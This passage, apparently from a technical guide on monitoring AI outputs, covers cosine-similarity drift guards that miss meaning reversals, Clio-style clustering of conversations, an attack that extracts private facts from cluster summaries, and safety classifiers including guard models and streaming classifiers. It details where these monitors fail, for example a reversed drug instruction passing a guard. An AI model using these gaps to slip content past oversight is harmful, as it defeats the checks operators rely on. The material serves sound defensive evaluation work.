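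Kersting and colleagues give an example with SONAR, the encoder they use to compute their score. They took a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants and compared it with two edited versions. The version with "may very well be available" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while the version with "may not be available" scored higher, at 0.98. This is only one example, and an imperfect one, because "may be available" and "may not be available" can both be true.

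Cao (2025) ran a larger test in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then compared the original first sentence's similarity to its negation with its similarity to the second sentence in the pair. The table gives averages over the encoders, with the human ratings rescaled from 0 to 1.

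| Human rating of the original pair | Share of cases in which the negation was closer than the partner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (different or barely related) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly or fully equivalent) | 23% |

The encoders therefore treated a negated sentence much like a roughly equivalent one with some detail changed. One of Cao's examples is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which people rated 0.96 similar to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". With gte-base-en-v1.5, this pair had a cosine of 0.82, while the first sentence and its negation had a cosine of 0.94. The negation also scored higher with seven of the other eight encoders, and the two pairs tied with the eighth.

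Cao also used a harder benchmark, SemAntoNeg, which combines negations with antonyms. The encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would score 33%. Eight general-purpose encoders averaged 59%, while the best of three larger encoders built on LLMs reached 82%. The study predates the leading encoders of 2026, which may do better.

### The August 2026 audit of cosine thresholds

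In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited the thresholds that agent systems apply to cosine similarity. One threshold came from a drift guard in a production system, which is meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The guard embeds both instructions with nomic-embed-text-v1.5, shortens each embedding to 256 dimensions, and raises the alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60.

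Frias tested the guard on two sets of rewritten instructions. The first had 26 rewrites that changed the meaning and 5 that kept it. The second had 30 that changed the meaning and 10 that kept it, and came from a separate LLM session with no access to the first set or the code. The guard didn't trigger on any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. In an instruction about participants who report chest tightness, one of these rewrites changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", and its cosine similarity with the original was 0.96.

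The guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites. No changed instruction had a cosine below 0.83, so a threshold of 0.60 could not have caught any. A higher threshold would have flagged faithful rewrites too, since their cosines ran from 0.87 to 0.99. Balanced accuracy averages the share of changed texts a check flags and the share of faithful texts it passes, so a check that flags nothing scores 0.5. The best threshold scored below 0.58, even when Frias chose it on the test data.

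Some changes were harder to detect than others. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 at chance and 0 if every changed instruction is closer to the original than every faithful one.

| Change to the instruction | AUC, first set | AUC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.48 | 0.47 |

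Each figure is based on few examples, but the pattern matters for operators because a test that uses only negated sentences would miss the worst cases, such as a changed dose or a rule reworded as a suggestion.

Frias then built a test that separates wording from meaning, using 20 short texts with four variants each. The variants either keep or reverse the original meaning, in either similar or different words. Frias ran the 80 pairs through nine configurations of seven encoders. All nine distinguished similar from different wording almost perfectly, with AUCs from 0.975 to 1. When the amount of shared wording was held constant, their AUCs for distinguishing kept from reversed meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The production guard's configuration scored 0.54 and 0.44 on the two meaning tasks, which is about chance.

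The two strongest encoder configurations did much better, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90 when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. Some embeddings therefore contain information about reversals, but a single threshold doesn't work well for detecting them. The best threshold for texts with similar wording differed from the best one for texts with different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task, and it isn't known in deployment which case applies.

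Frias also tried five thresholds from existing software and vendor advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) with every configuration on both tasks. Balanced accuracy over these 90 combinations had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.70. Two widely available components also did badly at their default settings:

- LlamaIndex's answer evaluator accepts an answer whose cosine with a reference answer is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers.
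- LangChain's redundancy filter removes documents that look like duplicates, with a threshold of 0.95. In 20% to 90% of cases, it dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept.

Frias examined the test suites of four such components and found no pair of texts with shared wording but opposite meanings. A component could therefore pass all its tests without the developer finding the fault.

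The audit is small, with ten pairs for each combination of task, wording and meaning. One annotator supplied the labels, and an LLM wrote the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions. Only one of the systems was an actual deployment. The results show that a shipped threshold can fail completely, but not how often thresholds fail elsewhere.

### Why both results can be true

Kong and colleagues compared conversations that differed in topic, argument and wording at once. A measure that captures only topic would put many of these pairs in roughly the right order. Frias kept the topic fixed and changed only a word or two, so topic could not help distinguish the texts.

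A high correlation can also hide a few serious mistakes. Suppose a distance measure ranks 198 of 200 pairs perfectly but ranks the other two, both reversals, as the most similar pairs when they should be the least similar. Spearman's ρ would still have a magnitude of 0.94, even though those two pairs might be the only ones that mattered to an operator.

Results also depend on how the test texts are written. In another experiment, Kersting and colleagues had an LLM rewrite sentences from the Code of Federal Regulations. They told it either to preserve the meaning with only slight changes in wording, or to contradict or radically distort the sentence. The faithful rewrites therefore stayed closer to the originals in both wording and meaning, and plain cosine similarity worked fairly well, with an AUC of 0.92. When the thresholds were tuned so that the method classified half of the cases, it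 detected 75% of the altered texts and wrongly flagged only 6 of 10,606 faithful ones.

Frias found the opposite when faithful versions used new words and reversals kept the old ones. Average word overlap with the original was about 0.06 for the faithful versions and 0.72 for the reversals. The AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, because every reversal was closer to the original than any faithful version was. Frias argues that people tend to write this way, since reversing a sentence takes one word while restating it takes many. If so, plain cosine similarity is least reliable on natural rewrites.

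This is probably partly because training mainly rewards encoders for telling topics apart, not for telling 5 mg from 50 mg. Truth is even harder to detect from an embedding, because the embedding depends only on the text. "The limit is 50 mg" has the same embedding before and after the limit changes, even if the change makes the sentence false. An embedding evaluator should therefore detect when users move from recipes to tax advice, but it may well miss when a model starts giving the opposite tax advice.

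### When the baseline is wrong

Even an exact match with the baseline can be unacceptable. If a company raises a fee from £20 to £25, last month's correct answer is now wrong, though its cosine similarity with the baseline is still 1. An exact match is also wrong when the answer belongs to a different question. Frias found a semantic cache with a default similarity threshold of 0.8. Such a cache saves computation by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. If its encoder also gives opposite meanings similar embeddings, it could answer "Can I take this with alcohol?" with the stored reply to "Can I take this without alcohol?"

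A faulty baseline can also make bad outputs look normal. Kong and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 2, Microsoft's Phi-4 was writing nonsense by the second round, but the average distance between its first ten rounds and later stretches was only 0.02, compared with 0.15 at a temperature of 0. An operator who used those ten rounds as the baseline would have found the later nonsense almost identical to it.

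### Repairs and their results

The cheapest repair changes the weights of an embedding's dimensions and leaves the encoder alone. Cao uses triplets of a text, its paraphrase and its negation. For each dimension k, he calculates how much it adds to the cosine between text and paraphrase, subtracts what it adds to the cosine between text and negation, and averages the result over all triplets. After dividing by the largest average, he calls this v_k and sets the weight to

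w_k = exp(a · v_k) / Σᵢ exp(a · vᵢ)

The constant a controls how much more weight goes to dimensions that respond to negation. For example, suppose three dimensions add 0.70, 0.05 and 0.10 to the cosine with the paraphrase, and 0.70, 0.20 and 0 to the cosine with the negation. The totals are 0.85 and 0.90, so the negation is closer. The differences are 0, −0.15 and 0.10, and dividing by 0.10 gives v = (0, −1.5, 1). With a = 1, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.22 : 2.72, which greatly increases the influence of the third dimension, which responds to negation, and reduces that of the second, which had brought the negation closer.

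This raised how often the eight general-purpose encoders chose a paraphrase over a simple negation from 77% to 82%. The correlation between their similarity scores and human ratings fell by about one percentage point. On SemAntoNeg, weights trained on just 200 of its examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%. Weights trained on the simple negations raised SemAntoNeg accuracy by only about two points, so the training examples should resemble the errors the operator wants to catch. Cao didn't test changed quantities or weakened obligations, so the method may not help with the worst cases in Frias's audit.

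Frias tried three other repairs on the drift guard's two sets of instructions: a better encoder, a logistic regression on both cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap, and an entailment model. An entailment model reads two texts together and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The encoder and regression figures are balanced accuracies and the entailment figures are AUCs, so chance is 0.5 for all of them.

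| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Cosine plus word overlap | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Entailment model | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Two of the repairs looked useful until Frias tried them on texts from the separate session. He had predicted that the regression would pass this test. This second set has only ten faithful rewrites, so the figures are uncertain (the 95% interval for the entailment model runs from 0.36 to 0.71), but they give no reason to trust any of the three repairs.

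Entailment models may do better after training on the operator's own subject. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on a medical entailment test. BioFinder, an LLM the team fine-tuned partly on 13,698 entailment examples, was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for GPT-4 and 27.0% for RoBERTa-large-mnli, a standard entailment model. BioFinder's training matched the task, so its score is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on other subjects.

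An operator who uses an entailment model should run it in both directions. "Staff must check the dose" implies "Staff should check the dose", so the weakened version would pass a test in that direction alone. It would fail the reverse test, because "should" doesn't imply "must".

Another option is to pair the embedding with a classifier that reads the text. Frias suggests a judge that reads both texts and is used only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch, but he didn't test one. If the classifier reads only the texts that the cosine check flags, it would have received none of the 56 changed instructions. It is better to use the embedding to find the most similar baseline text and then have the judge compare the output with it, even though an LLM judge costs more per output. A policy classifier needs no baseline text, so a high similarity score can't make it miss a changed instruction,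 but it would catch the order to administer the drug only if its policy covered unsafe medical instructions.

### A test for an existing threshold

Frias has released his test as software that runs offline, but an operator can do a simpler version by hand:

1. Pick 50 accepted outputs or instructions from real use.
2. Ask someone who didn't build the check to write four variants of each, as in the table below. The reversals should include negations, changed quantities, weakened obligations and missing conditions.
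3. Embed everything with the production settings, including the same prefix, vector length and way of splitting long texts.
4. At the current threshold, count how many reversals pass and how many faithful variants the check flags.

For the instruction "Staff must refund customers within 14 days of a return", the variants could be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Staff must repay customers within 14 days of a return. | Anyone who sends goods back has to get their money no more than two weeks later. |
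| Changed meaning | Staff must refund customers within 40 days of a return. | Anyone who sends goods back can wait months for their money. |

The operator should first compare the two variants with similar wording. If their cosines are about the same across the 50 examples, the encoder doesn't capture the difference and a new threshold won't help. If the encoder separates them, but faithful variants with different wording score below reversals with similar wording, no single threshold will work and the check needs a second reader. Even if the check catches all 50 reversals with similar wording, it could still miss up to about 6% of such reversals (at 95% confidence).

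## Grouping outputs to find content nobody listed

A similarity score compares an output with something the operator chose beforehand, such as a reference answer, an anchor or a centroid. It can show that an output is unusual, but not that 300 others are unusual in the same way. Clustering groups outputs that are similar to each other, so it needs no reference text and can reveal kinds of content that existing policies and metrics don't cover. For example, a shop might discover that 2% of its support chatbot's answers are horoscopes. Automated audits before release also look for problems nobody has listed, but clustering can find them in real traffic.

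*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

### How Clio forms and names clusters

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and extracts facets, which are attributes such as the language, the number of turns or the user's request. Ordinary code can count the turns. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, summarizes the request in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.

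An encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, then turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. Because Clio embeds the summary and not the conversation, which conversations end up close together depends on the question the summary answers. If the question is "What does the user want?", conversations with similar tasks end up together. To monitor outputs, an operator should instead ask about the assistant's behaviour, for instance whether it pushed back.

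K-means sorts the embeddings e₁ to e_n into k clusters with centres c₁ to c_k. If a(i) is the cluster of embedding i, the algorithm tries to minimise

Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c_a(i)‖²

K-means clustering tries to minimise the total squared distance between the embeddings and the centres of their clusters. The algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose the embeddings are the single numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The first assignment gives {1} and {2, 9, 10}, so the centres move to 1 and 7. Now 2 is closer to the first centre, so the clusters become {1, 2} and {9, 10}, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5. With real data, different starting centres can lead to different final clusters.

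The formula can't determine k, because the minimum total falls as k rises and reaches zero when every output has its own cluster. Anthropic increases k with the size of the dataset, often to many thousands, but keeps the exact values secret so that nobody can work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice. Its cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster. For *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified copy of Clio at Google and chose k to give about 150 per cluster.

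To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 closest summaries from outside it. The outside summaries help it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. Claude then proposes broader categories, assigns each cluster to one of them, and repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. In one example, a request for a caption for a marketing video went into a cluster on social media captions, under a category on social media content, under a broader one on digital marketing.

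Clio has four privacy filters. The prompts for the summaries and the cluster descriptions both forbid private information. Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any cluster description that still appears to contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model judged that about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

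### Tests on data with known answers

Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages across 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set, with 18 categories of harmful content such as illegal drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%.

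The test gave Clio the 20 category names, so the 94% doesn't measure how well it discovers categories. When Clio had to invent the categories, Tamkin and colleagues judged the results only by inspection. Most were sensible, but Clio put many geopolitical questions in a category that also covered technical troubleshooting. Claude also wrote the test conversations, which are probably tidier than real ones.

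Reviewers also checked real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations with several topics.

All these figures concern what a conversation is about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests did not validate Clio on questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which are the questions someone evaluating outputs would ask. The appendix also reports that Claude tends to overstate problems. It may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats as overconfident. Claude will find a flaw in every conversation if asked for one, so Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable".

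### Finding misuse and classifier errors

Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators decided the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also found a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues report that simple string matching would have missed several of these cases. Authorised staff reviewed the suspicious clusters, because Anthropic doesn't automatically punish accounts for appearing in one.

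Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Anthropic then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the clusters where the two disagreed were the useful ones:

- **Low rating, many flags:** CV advice, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. These were probably false positives.
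- **High rating, few flags:** translations of sexually explicit text, which the classifiers often missed, and unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, of which they flagged only 31%.

Claude's ratings can also be wrong. On 200 conversations, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.84. A disagreement between the classifier and Claude's rating shows an operator which cluster to check, but someone still has to read examples to find out which is wrong.

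### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, at the 2024 prices of the two Claude models.

| Stage | Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting one facet | Claude 3 Haiku | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 |
| Naming clusters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 |
| Building the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 |

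Reading the conversations accounts for 92% of the total. The estimate leaves out the encoder, k-means and the privacy auditor. It also assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At an average of 10,000 tokens, which is plausible for coding sessions, the same run would cost about $274.

### What Clio has led to

Anthropic later applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people use Claude for. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. A Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. An Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is studying how much time coding agents save. When such a study reveals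 misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its Safeguards team.

The outside groups couldn't read the conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic withheld one facet from the Oxford group because it suspected its prompt was badly phrased. An operator should check a new question on a sample of its own traffic that someone is allowed to read.

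### Comparing shares from month to month

A cluster's share is the number of outputs in it divided by the total number of outputs. The shares form a distribution, which an operator can compare from one month to the next, share by share or with a single distance between the two months' distributions.

The comparison only works if the clusters stay the same, and Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings. Suppose a run in January puts 6% of outputs in a cluster on job applications. In February the traffic is identical, but a new run splits that cluster into CVs (3.5%) and cover letters (2.5%). It would look to the operator as if one topic had shrunk and another had appeared.

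To avoid this, the operator can store January's centres and assign each February output to the nearest one, without running k-means again. Liu and colleagues assign conversations to fixed centres in the same way within a single run. The facet question, the summarising model, the encoder and the sampling method must also stay the same. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations and sometimes sampled single outputs. Sampling single outputs gives long conversations more weight, so switching methods could change the shares by itself. They also planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models. That may improve the summaries, but after each change the operator would need to summarise and assign the baseline sample again.

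For a single comparison, clustering both periods together also works. METR's sample came from a window around the release of a Claude model, so one clustering run covered usage before and after the release.

Frozen clusters can't reveal a new topic, because every output goes to the nearest old centre, however far away it is. The operator can partly fix this by recording that distance. If 1% of January's outputs lay beyond some threshold and 3% of February's do, those distant outputs are worth clustering separately.

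Small clusters also vary by chance, so a modest rise in one is weak evidence of a real increase. Anthropic recommends categorical classifiers for measuring how common something is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains. An operator can use clustering to discover a category, then write a definition that a classifier can apply every month.

### Can cluster summaries leak private facts?

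A cluster description summarises many people's conversations but may still contain a fact about one person. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that extensive testing has validated that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on how reliable such tests are.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. This is unsurprising, since quoting a conversation also copies any address in it. Clio instead prompts its model to paraphrase. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and redacting anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero. But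 the redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings, and the test counted only exact matches, so it would have missed identifying details that had been reworded.

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) provides stronger evidence against Clio itself. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. They assumed an attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the data. With Claude models, the attacker identified the person's disease in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew more symptoms, the attack produced an answer in only 2% of cases, but those answers were all correct. Clio's automated privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 leaking descriptions it was given, and gave more than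 half of them its best score.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether the attack is feasible. It argues in its appendix that planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human review. It also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the 2026 studies' results and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

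Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. They are right that a failed attempt to identify users from finished results is weak evidence that an attacker who can influence the data would also fail. But their attack's success rate fell sharply as the dataset grew, and they never tried it on the live system. The risk is probably low for a large random sample of heavy traffic, and higher for a company that clusters a few thousand conversations and publishes the descriptions.

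Liu and colleagues offer a formal guarantee instead, called differential privacy. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, M the procedure, and E any set of possible results. The guarantee is

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

With small ε and δ, adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, and by writing each description from only the selected keywords. Annamalai and colleagues found that even a weak privacy setting (ε = 25) made the attacker's answers much less reliable. They also point out, citing Liu and colleagues, that Urania's descriptions cover topics less well even at weak settings.

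### Why rare content disappears

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Suppose three outputs about an unlisted danger land in a cluster of 150. The model that names the cluster reads a random sample of 50 summaries, and there is a 29% chance that the sample includes none of the three. Even if it includes one, the name will probably describe the other 49.

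If the rare outputs form a small cluster, the privacy threshold may remove it. Mehta's safeguards cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small, which can combine unrelated activities under one description. For safety investigations, it turns off the size thresholds and the cluster audit, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff.

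Filtering the traffic before clustering also helps, because 30 outputs that make up only 0.03% of 100,000 would make up 3% of a selected 1,000. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and then clustered only those, which helped it find campaign material that broke its rules. Someone has to name the subject before using such a filter, but not before selecting the outputs furthest from the frozen centres. A single dangerous output will never form a cluster, so catching it requires a check that scores each output separately.

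## What a policy classifier decides

A policy classifier scores every output separately, so it can catch a dangerous answer that occurs only once. Whether it does depends on the classifier, the policy's wording, how much of the conversation the classifier receives, and the threshold the operator sets.

### From a policy to a label

A policy is a text that states what counts as a violation. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts: instructions for the answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and a few short examples near the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict.

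The unit of content is the text that gets the label: a prompt, an output, or the two together. The taxonomy is the list of categories the policy covers, such as self-harm or weapons, and one text can belong to several. For a prompt x and an output y, the classifier computes a score s_k(x, y) between 0 and 1 for each category k. The operator chooses a threshold θ_k, and the output violates category k if

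s_k(x, y) ≥ θ_k

A score of 0.6 counts as a violation at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable outputs.

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer: "The limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours. More can damage the liver before any symptoms appear, so anyone who has taken more should get medical help now." The table shows how the answer's label changes with the policy and the prompt.

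| The policy forbids | Output alone | With a nurse's question about overdose | With a question from someone who wants to harm themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging an overdose or explaining how to take one | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| Giving dose figures to users who say they want to harm themselves | Can't be decided | Passes | Violates |
| Giving any dose figures | Violates | Violates | Violates |

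The last policy might suit a shop's chatbot, but it would make a hospital's chatbot useless. The "unclear" case needs a more precise policy, because the answer urges the user to get help but also tells them roughly where the danger begins. For example, a sample policy for teenagers in OpenAI's guide allows advice to call poison control after taking too much medication, but forbids encouraging anyone to try an online overdose challenge.

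A classifier can also label the prompt alone. The user's last question may violate a policy on prompts even if the model refuses to answer it, so prompt labels measure what users ask for, not what the model tells them.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) also mention a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. They point out that harmful and harmless answers on such subjects share a topic and vocabulary, and differ mainly in intent and in how directly someone could act on them. A classifier has to learn that difference from its training data or the policy text.

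### Small encoders with a classification head

One design takes an encoder like those used in embedding models and adds a classification head, a small network that turns the encoder's vectors into a score for each label. Training usually adjusts both, whereas the logistic regression described earlier keeps the embeddings fixed.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a version with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of task names and their possible labels, with a marker before each label, and then the text to classify. The encoder processes everything together, so the vector at each marker reflects both the label and the text. The head turns that vector into a logit, which can be any real number.

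If exactly one label can apply, a softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

P(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Harm categories can overlap, so the model converts each category's logit to a probability separately, with 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A logit of 1.5 for self-harm gives 0.82, and a logit of −2 for weapons gives 0.12. At GLiGuard's threshold of 0.5, the text would get only the self-harm label.

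Zaratiana and colleagues trained the model on WildGuardTrain, an existing collection of labelled prompts and responses. GPT-4.1 added harm categories to the unsafe examples, so the category labels may contain its mistakes.

GLiGuard includes a rule that marks a response as safe whenever the model detects a refusal. This rule could mark as safe an answer that begins "I can't help with that" and then gives the instructions anyway. Lenin and colleagues count such answers as unsafe, since only the content matters. GLiGuard's main published results combine the safety label with the harm categories and don't use the refusal rule.

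### Guard models that write a verdict

A guard model is a model released specifically for policy classification. Meta's Llama Guard, introduced in 2023, established the most common type, an LLM that receives a taxonomy and a conversation. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the category of any violation. It can classify prompts and responses.

An operator who wants a score, and not just the word, can use the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible words:

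s = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.54 and "safe" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies forbid and others allow. Its strict mode treats this content as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an earlier model from Lenin's company Astroware, classifies only prompts, but its report describes in unusual detail how the developers made its training data. They wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, following the approach of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. LLMs then wrote harmful prompts for the subcategories, each paired with a harmless prompt that has the same topic and similar vocabulary. For arson, for example, the harmless prompts are about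 fire investigation. Without them, the classifier could learn to treat the word "accelerant" itself as a violation.

The model outputs one of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a category, and the label's probability serves as the confidence score. Each label has its own threshold, so an operator can flag possible weapons content at a lower confidence than possible legal advice.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, read the score from the output's own tokens instead of a verdict word. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the output would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe:

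r = log P(output | prompt, unsafe) − log P(output | prompt, safe)

The classifier estimates both terms by hiding some of the output's tokens and measuring how well it predicts them under each label. If the terms are −118 and −120, r is 2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88, assuming both labels were equally likely beforehand. Because every token of the output contributes to the score, a single alarming word should matter less. The researchers trained the classifier on 40,000 labelled examples.

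### Reasoning models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy itself. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier has to infer the rule from them. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, take the policy as part of the input, so the operator can change the rule by editing the policy. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the text, then gives a label in the format the policy specifies.

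The models follow an approach OpenAI first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The written reasoning can help a reviewer find the relevant rule, but it doesn't prove why the model chose the label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content that doesn't reflect the policy.

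Reading a score from such a model is harder because the probability of the label depends on the reasoning before it. If that reasoning ends with "so this violates rule 2", the model will almost certainly write "violates" next, even if the case was close. An operator could instead run the model ten times with some randomness and use the share of runs that end in "violates", but this takes ten times the computation. OpenAI's guide also shows a format in which the model writes "high" for its confidence, but that word is generated text, not a measured probability.

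The guide suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing, although policies of about 10,000 tokens can still give reasonable results. The model can apply several policies at once, with a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it, so a classifier that waits for the finished text may be too late to stop a harmful one. A streaming classifier scores the answer so far after each new token. Partial answers are harder to score because they are ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a dangerous procedure.

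Their HaloGuard 2.0 computes, for each token t, the probability p_t that the answer up to that point is unsafe, given the prompt. It flags the answer at the first token where either

- p_t is at least 0.975, or
- p_t and the previous score are both at least 0.70.

If the token scores are 0.20, 0.80, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, the classifier does not flag the answer at the isolated 0.80 but does flag it at the fifth token. The higher threshold is meant to catch harmful answers that are only about one token long.

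To train such a classifier, developers need to know where in each answer the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues label tokens before that point as safe and later ones as unsafe. But in their initial training set, only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers contained any safe text before the harm. A classifier could do well on this data by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer, and theirs largely did. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. If that means labelling both answers correctly, tossing a coin for each answer would get 25%.

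The researchers then added 106,043 responses aimed at the classifier's mistakes. About half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. The researchers trained a corrected model on the added responses and averaged its parameters with the original's. The average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

According to Lenin and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream located the onset of harm automatically. They cut off each unsafe answer at different points, generated continuations, and looked for the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe. An LLM judge then confirmed that point.

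In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train StreamGuard to predict the risk of what comes next instead of detecting harm that has already appeared. For a partial answer, they generate 16 continuations with four LLMs, use Qwen3Guard to score each completed answer from 0 to 1, and take the average as the training target. If 12 completed answers score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard can therefore give a high score before any harmful text has appeared.

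The classifier was tested on 813 unsafe responses. A flag counted as on time if it came by the end of the passage marked as unsafe.

| | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

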